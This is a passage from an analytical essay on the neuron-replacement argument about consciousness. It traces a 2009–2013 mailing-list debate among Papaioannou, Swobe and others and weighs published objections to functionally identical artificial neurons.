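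Swobe does worse because he needs the stronger claim. Any effect of experience on a neuron must include a physical change, such as a pulse leaving slightly earlier. If these changes follow computable laws, a program can calculate them without having the experience. This would be true even if an immaterial soul were moving the neurons, provided it followed computable rules. Papaioannou's charge was therefore right on this point, because Swobe's feedback loop stops p-neurons from working only if the effects of experience are uncomputable.

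Searle escapes the contradiction, but if the four claims are all true, the patient no longer understands language and yet acts as if nothing were missing. Whether that is absurd depends on the premise about noticing, which the four claims neither prove nor rule out.

### Could anyone build a functionally identical part?

Another reason to doubt that p-neurons would work is that biological neurons do much more than add up signals and fire. Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, used to regard such artificial neurons as an important reason to care about digital consciousness, but has changed his mind. He gives the example of ephaptic coupling, in which the brain's electric field affects neurons without any synapse between them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, uses an example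 from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Nitric oxide, which carries messages between neurons, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it in an infeasible number of places. Seth also cites evidence that some of a neuron's pulses protect it from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, which would mean that what it signals depends partly on its metabolism.

Papaioannou had already allowed for modelling down to the molecules. His remark about mitochondria suggests the general answer that an artificial part must reproduce the effect of any detail that influences the rest of the brain, but can omit other details. A chip doesn't need protection from oxygen compounds, but it must still send the protective pulses whenever a living cell would.

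Mitchell Porter, who once worked on quantum theories of mind with the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, made a similar point in a comment on Parra's post. Porter shares Parra's doubts about computational theories of consciousness, but said that the extra processes only call for a finer-grained simulation. Parra replied that if consciousness is a particular physical substrate, a simulation that leaves out the finer levels will not be conscious. This reply gives a reason to think that p-neurons would lack experience, but not that they would fail to work. Another commenter, Derek Shiller, raised a problem for theories that locate consciousness in quantum effects. People's beliefs about their own consciousness are large-scale facts about the brain, and Shiller could see no obvious way for the quantum effects to influence them. If the effects don't influence them, people would hold the same beliefs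 whether or not those beliefs were true.

Speed is a more serious problem for a p-neuron than for a simulation of a whole brain. The simulation could run slowly as long as it kept the relative timing of events right, but a p-neuron has to keep up with the living neurons around it. Parra compares a slow p-neuron to a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians correctly but takes seconds to do it. He adds that simulating even some simple systems at a deep enough level of physics could take longer than the age of the universe. But he does not show that neurons respond to each other's behaviour in anything like that detail. Neurons fire over milliseconds, and computer chips switch about a million times faster, which leaves a lot of time for calculation.

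In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objects to the idea of a perfect functional duplicate. He argues that functional similarity comes in degrees. An artificial neuron might respond a millisecond later or move a few more ions than the original, and he thinks the question of how exact a "perfect" copy must be is badly posed. Small differences build up as the replacement goes on, so he sees no reason to think that experience stays the same.

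Chalmers replied to him with a passage from his book *The Conscious Mind*. Neurons are noisy, so a natural neuron's output in a given situation can fall anywhere within a range, and an artificial neuron only has to stay within that range. Godfrey-Smith answered that neurons also change with use, and that comparing single operations misses how the differences compound. He is right that tiny errors add up. If each of a hundred billion p-neurons misfired once a year, there would be more than 3,000 misfires a second. But natural noise compounds too, and a natural brain started twice from the same state would not behave in exactly the same way both times. The engineers have to match the probabilities, including how they change with use. A very slight error in these would probably change the patient's behaviour very slightly, and it would be surprising if the patient lost all understanding of language.

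Godfrey-Smith also suspects that experience depends not only on connections between cells but also on large-scale electrical rhythms, which an artificial part might leave out. He describes an experiment in which researchers showed fruit flies a large object and a small one, flickering at different rates. Flies usually prefer the large one, and a rhythm in their brains tended to keep time with its flicker. When the researchers stimulated a reward circuit to make the small object more interesting, the rhythm matched that object's flicker instead. This links the rhythm to attention, though not yet to experience. If neurons respond to such rhythms, a functionally identical part must participate in them too, and sending the right pulses down the right fibres may not be enough.

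Fekete and Edelman (2012) raise a different doubt in *The (lack of) mental life of some machines*. They analyse a digital computer that simulates a network of neurons, and argue that the computer matches the network only partially. One can describe a physical system at many levels, and whether it has a mental life cannot depend on which level an observer picks. They conclude that if machines can be conscious at all, only analogue machines that change continuously over time can be. If they are right, computationalism is false, but a machine of the kind they allow might still do a neuron's job and have the experience that goes with it. Their conclusion does not imply that a p-neuron would send the wrong signals.

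Most of these difficulties are practical and don't affect Papaioannou's argument. He concluded that experience would be duplicated "if it is possible to duplicate the behaviour of neural tissue", and one can reason about a part that nobody will ever have the skill or money to build. It would matter, however, if the laws of nature ruled the part out. Seth says it is hard to learn much about the actual world by "just imagining" something that those laws probably forbid. This is fair, because Chalmers's argument is about what happens under the actual laws. Papaioannou therefore needs a part that those laws allow, with errors small enough to disappear into the brain's own noise. Seth suspects that it may be impossible to separate what brains do from what they are, but he grants that his examples do not disprove the possibility of a conscious silicon brain, and nobody has yet identified a law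 of nature that rules out a working p-neuron.

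## Later exchanges on simulation, and what each side conceded

By mid-January 2010, list members were arguing about what a simulation is. One of them, Ben Zaiboc, complained that Swobe did not appreciate the difference between a simulation and a description. Swobe replied on 18 January that a digital simulation is nothing more than a digital description, and that his critics were confusing simulations with copies.

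Swobe argued that a digital copy duplicates something that was already digital. Anyone who loads Microsoft Word onto two computers has two real instances of Word, each with all the properties of the original. An apple is not digital, so a computer can only simulate it. The simulation may look very like a real apple, but nobody can eat it. Swobe called digital copies of non-digital things "logically, philosophically and technologically impossible". He added that the brain, which he called "just one very smart apple", also appears to be non-digital.

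Swobe also said that simulations lose "the real properties of the originals", but the apple example doesn't establish this in general, because some properties survive simulation. A program that simulates a slide rule, which is a non-digital object, will multiply two numbers correctly, although the program has no length or weight. The apple is a good model for the brain only if understanding is more like being edible than like multiplying. Swobe thought it was, but the distinction between copies and simulations doesn't support that view.

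### The thermostat on the wall

Messick answered on 22 January. He first disputed that brains are non-digital. A logic chip accepts a range of input voltages but treats each as either a zero or a one, so small errors don't build up from one stage to the next. Similarly, a neuron fires a pulse of fairly uniform size once its input crosses a threshold. This comparison shows less than Messick wanted, because the timing of the pulses can vary continuously, and an engineer who reproduced every pulse with a program would still not have copied the cell the way one copies Word.

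Messick's second point was better. He substituted a thermostat for the apple in Swobe's sentences. By the same reasoning, a digital simulation of a thermostat could not regulate a room's temperature. But Messick said that most thermostats in use were digital simulations of analogue ones, and they "manage to get the job done anyway".

Swobe replied that modern thermostats contain digital circuitry but are not simulations of analogue thermostats. If you scanned an analogue thermostat into a computer, he said, you would see a simulated thermostat on your screen that could not affect the temperature of your room. Messick quoted this on 23 January and answered by connecting the simulation to the room.

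In an analogue thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the temperature changes and tips a switch that controls the furnace. Messick imagined a supercomputer that simulates the strip atom by atom, taking input from an electronic temperature sensor and operating a relay. It would regulate the temperature of a real room. An engineer might then notice a simple relationship between the temperature and the position of the switch, and replace the supercomputer with a small processor that makes one comparison. Messick thought that the processor was still simulating the strip. His use of "simulating" is debatable, but either system would heat the room.

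Messick would build a p-neuron on the same plan, with sensors to detect the firing of nearby neurons, a processor to work out how the natural neuron would respond, and outputs to signal other neurons. This makes it much more like the device on the wall than the picture on the screen. Swobe's reply about modern thermostats supports this. If a digital thermostat isn't a simulation because it does a real job in a real room, then neither is a p-neuron, and Swobe's remarks about apples don't apply to it.

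However, the digital thermostat, like the pacemaker, does the old part's job by other means, and nothing inside it bends. Messick's example is a good reason to think a program could make a p-neuron fire at the right moments, which Swobe had denied in December. But someone who thinks experience is more like the bending than like controlling the temperature can accept everything Messick said about thermostats.

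Messick also claimed that engineers could already do all of this, and gave two medical examples. Cochlear implants turn sound into neural signals. In a 2006 *Nature* study, a paralysed patient known as MN used 96 electrodes in the motor cortex to move a cursor, operate a television, and open and close an artificial hand. (Messick wrote that MN had opened "real" e-mail, but according to the summary he quoted, the e-mail was simulated.) Neither device replaces a neuron in the middle of the brain. The implant sends signals in and the electrodes read signals out, so Swobe could accept both examples and still say that the patient's own neurons do all the understanding.

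### The artificial visual cortex

Swobe said something close to this in April 2013. Papaioannou had proposed replacing his visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, with an artificial one that gave the same outputs for the same inputs. Swobe granted that creating such simulated sensory inputs seemed possible. But he said that sunglasses also change our visual inputs, and asked whether we were supposed to think they are conscious. He also imagined a calculator in his head, connected to the right neurons. It would give him the right answers, but he would have nothing to do with the calculations.

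The remark about sunglasses treats the visual cortex as supplying pictures to a mind elsewhere. That might be tolerable for one brain region, but Papaioannou could go on to replace one region after another, and they can't all merely serve some other part.

Papaioannou answered the calculator example on 25 April by comparing the calculator to a wheelchair for someone with an arthritic knee. He said the person can get around, but it is completely different from walking, whereas an artificial joint can feel close to how the good knee felt. In his view, Swobe would notice that his answers came from a calculator because it doesn't send the rest of his brain the signals his own mental arithmetic would. A functionally identical part would send all of them.

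Papaioannou then described an engineer, "a simple fellow who knows nothing about philosophy", who treats a neuron as a machine like the knee.

1. The engineer records how the neuron behaves in a wide range of conditions. For example, it produces an electrical pulse of a particular shape when the concentration of a neurotransmitter reaches a threshold. The threshold shifts with the levels of sodium, potassium and calcium, the acidity, the temperature and the time since the last pulse.
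2. From these records the engineer makes a computer model, and uses it to program an artificial neuron. This has sensors for the same conditions, and stimulates its neighbours electrically or by releasing neurotransmitter from a store.
3. The engineer puts it in place of the original, tests the network, and adjusts the hardware and software until everything measures as normal.

Papaioannou asked Swobe whether neurons that passed these tests could fail to reproduce consciousness, and told him to "think about what that would mean". The message quotes Swobe as "Gordon", but the Yahoo address is the one Swobe had posted from in January 2010, and this Gordon remembers the earlier debate.

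The story shows how someone could test Swobe's claim that p-neurons would misbehave. If experience makes neurons fire in ways that no program can match, the engineer will keep adjusting the part and never get it to pass. Papaioannou had no such test result and stipulated that the neurons "do in fact function normally".

### Computable brains and digital rain

On 5 May 2013 "Gordon" replied to a member called Ben, who had been insisting that a digital computer can compute things that are not digital. "Gordon" agreed, saying it was "trivially true" that some description of the brain would allow a digital simulation of it, and that "Church's thesis applies to brains; their operations are in principle computable." He added that computers can also simulate rain storms, but nobody gets wet from the digital raindrops.

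Leitl quoted this the next day without giving a surname or address, but the writer is almost certainly Swobe. The subject line is the same as in April, when Swobe was posting as "Gordon", and the raindrop example makes the same point as the apple example. The wording also follows the passage from Searle that Papaioannou had sent Swobe in December 2009, including the phrase "some description of the brain" and the remark that the matter is trivial. Swobe repeated Searle's mistake about Church's thesis, but he clearly accepted the conclusion Searle drew from it.

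Leitl objected that wetness is a sensation the brain constructs from sensory data, so somebody inside the simulation would feel wet. Messick had said in 2010 that a simulated person should enjoy eating a simulated apple. Both men assumed that the simulated person has experiences, which Swobe denied. A simpler answer for p-neurons is that if the computer opens a real sprinkler whenever simulated rain falls, the people underneath get wet.

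Swobe's statement is hard to reconcile with his claim in December 2009 that replacement neurons "*won't* behave normally". He may have meant only that a computer can simulate the brain roughly, as it simulates the weather, and a rough simulation would make a poor p-neuron. But he said the brain's operations are computable, and sending a pulse at a particular moment is one of them. Or he may have thought the calculations were possible in principle but that nobody could build a device small and fast enough to do them inside a skull. That would be consistent, but it is a doubt about engineering. In 2009 he had relied on the feedback loop, which cannot make p-neurons misfire if the brain's operations are computable.

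So Swobe could keep both statements only by giving up his argument for the earlier one. He had probably given up the earlier statement too, since in April he had already accepted that an artificial visual cortex could supply the right signals, and objected only to calling it conscious. Papaioannou had attributed the same position to Searle, that p-neurons work but understand nothing. Swobe then had to say whether a patient could lose all understanding of language without noticing, a question he had avoided in 2009 by denying that the parts would work.

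### Papaioannou's later versions

Papaioannou kept using the argument with other people. Allsop (2017), in *Theoretical Breakthrough?*, quotes a five-step version. In the last step, Papaioannou again tells the reader to think about what it would mean for experience to change while behaviour did not.

Brent Allsop used a simplified example in which the chemical glutamate has the quality of redness, glycine has the quality of greenness, and a single neuron compares the two. Papaioannou proposed replacing the glutamate with glycine, and the glutamate receptors with glycine receptors that open similar channels in the cell. The neuron would then fire as before, and the person would say that strawberries looked as red as ever. Allsop objected that the comparing neuron would now have glycine at both inputs and would still signal a difference, so the swap had destroyed its ability to compare.

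Like Swobe in 2009, Allsop expected a missing quality to show up as a change in behaviour. Papaioannou asked him where in the chain of chemical events the change would occur, and Allsop did not say. But Allsop's example does show how the person's report could be false. Papaioannou still needs the premise about noticing to rule that out, and telling people to think about it is not an argument for that premise.

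*Can philosophers produce scientific knowledge?* (Allsop 2021) quotes a later message in which Papaioannou said that the argument did not depend on any theory of physics. Even if the brain worked by magic from Zeus, he said, different magic from Apollo that could replicate its behaviour would replicate the consciousness too. He had defended the same functionalism in 2009 with the hypercomputer.

### The concessions

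In the messages discussed here, neither man openly conceded the main question of whether a working p-neuron would contribute understanding, but they did concede smaller points. The table also lists concessions that Papaioannou attributed to Swobe.

| Kind | Date | Who | Exact words | What they concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 28 December 2009 | Papaioannou | "It still remains a possibility" | That the brain uses uncomputable physics |
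| Open | 25 April 2013 | Swobe | "Granted, it does seem possible" | Simulated sensory inputs from an artificial visual cortex |
| Open | 5 May 2013 | Swobe | "their operations are in principle computable" | Brains |
| Conditional | 24 December 2009 | Swobe | "somewhat dim but not completely lose his grip on reality" | What might happen to a patient with p-neurons |
| Conditional | 28 December 2009 | Papaioannou | "a fatal blow for computationalism but not for functionalism" | What would follow if the brain is uncomputable |
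| Conditional | 6 January 2010 | Papaioannou | "this is a logically consistent position" | Denying that p-neurons would work because neurons are uncomputable |
| Attributed | 28 December 2009 | Papaioannou, of Swobe | "you've finally understood the problem" | Why p-neurons might fail |
| Attributed | 28 December 2009 | Papaioannou, of Swobe | "as you perhaps are now realising" | That Searle's position leads to absurd conclusions |
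| Attributed | 6 January 2010 | Papaioannou, of Swobe | "It seems that you do believe (unlike Searle)" | That neurons do something uncomputable |

The concessions attributed to Swobe are poor evidence of what he thought. Swobe did not mention computability in the passages Papaioannou was answering. Papaioannou inferred that Swobe must believe neurons are uncomputable, but in 2013 Swobe said the opposite.

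Swobe conceded the most in his statement of 5 May 2013, though he did not present it as a concession. He made it to Ben rather than Papaioannou, called it trivial, and did not mention what he had said about p-neurons in 2009.
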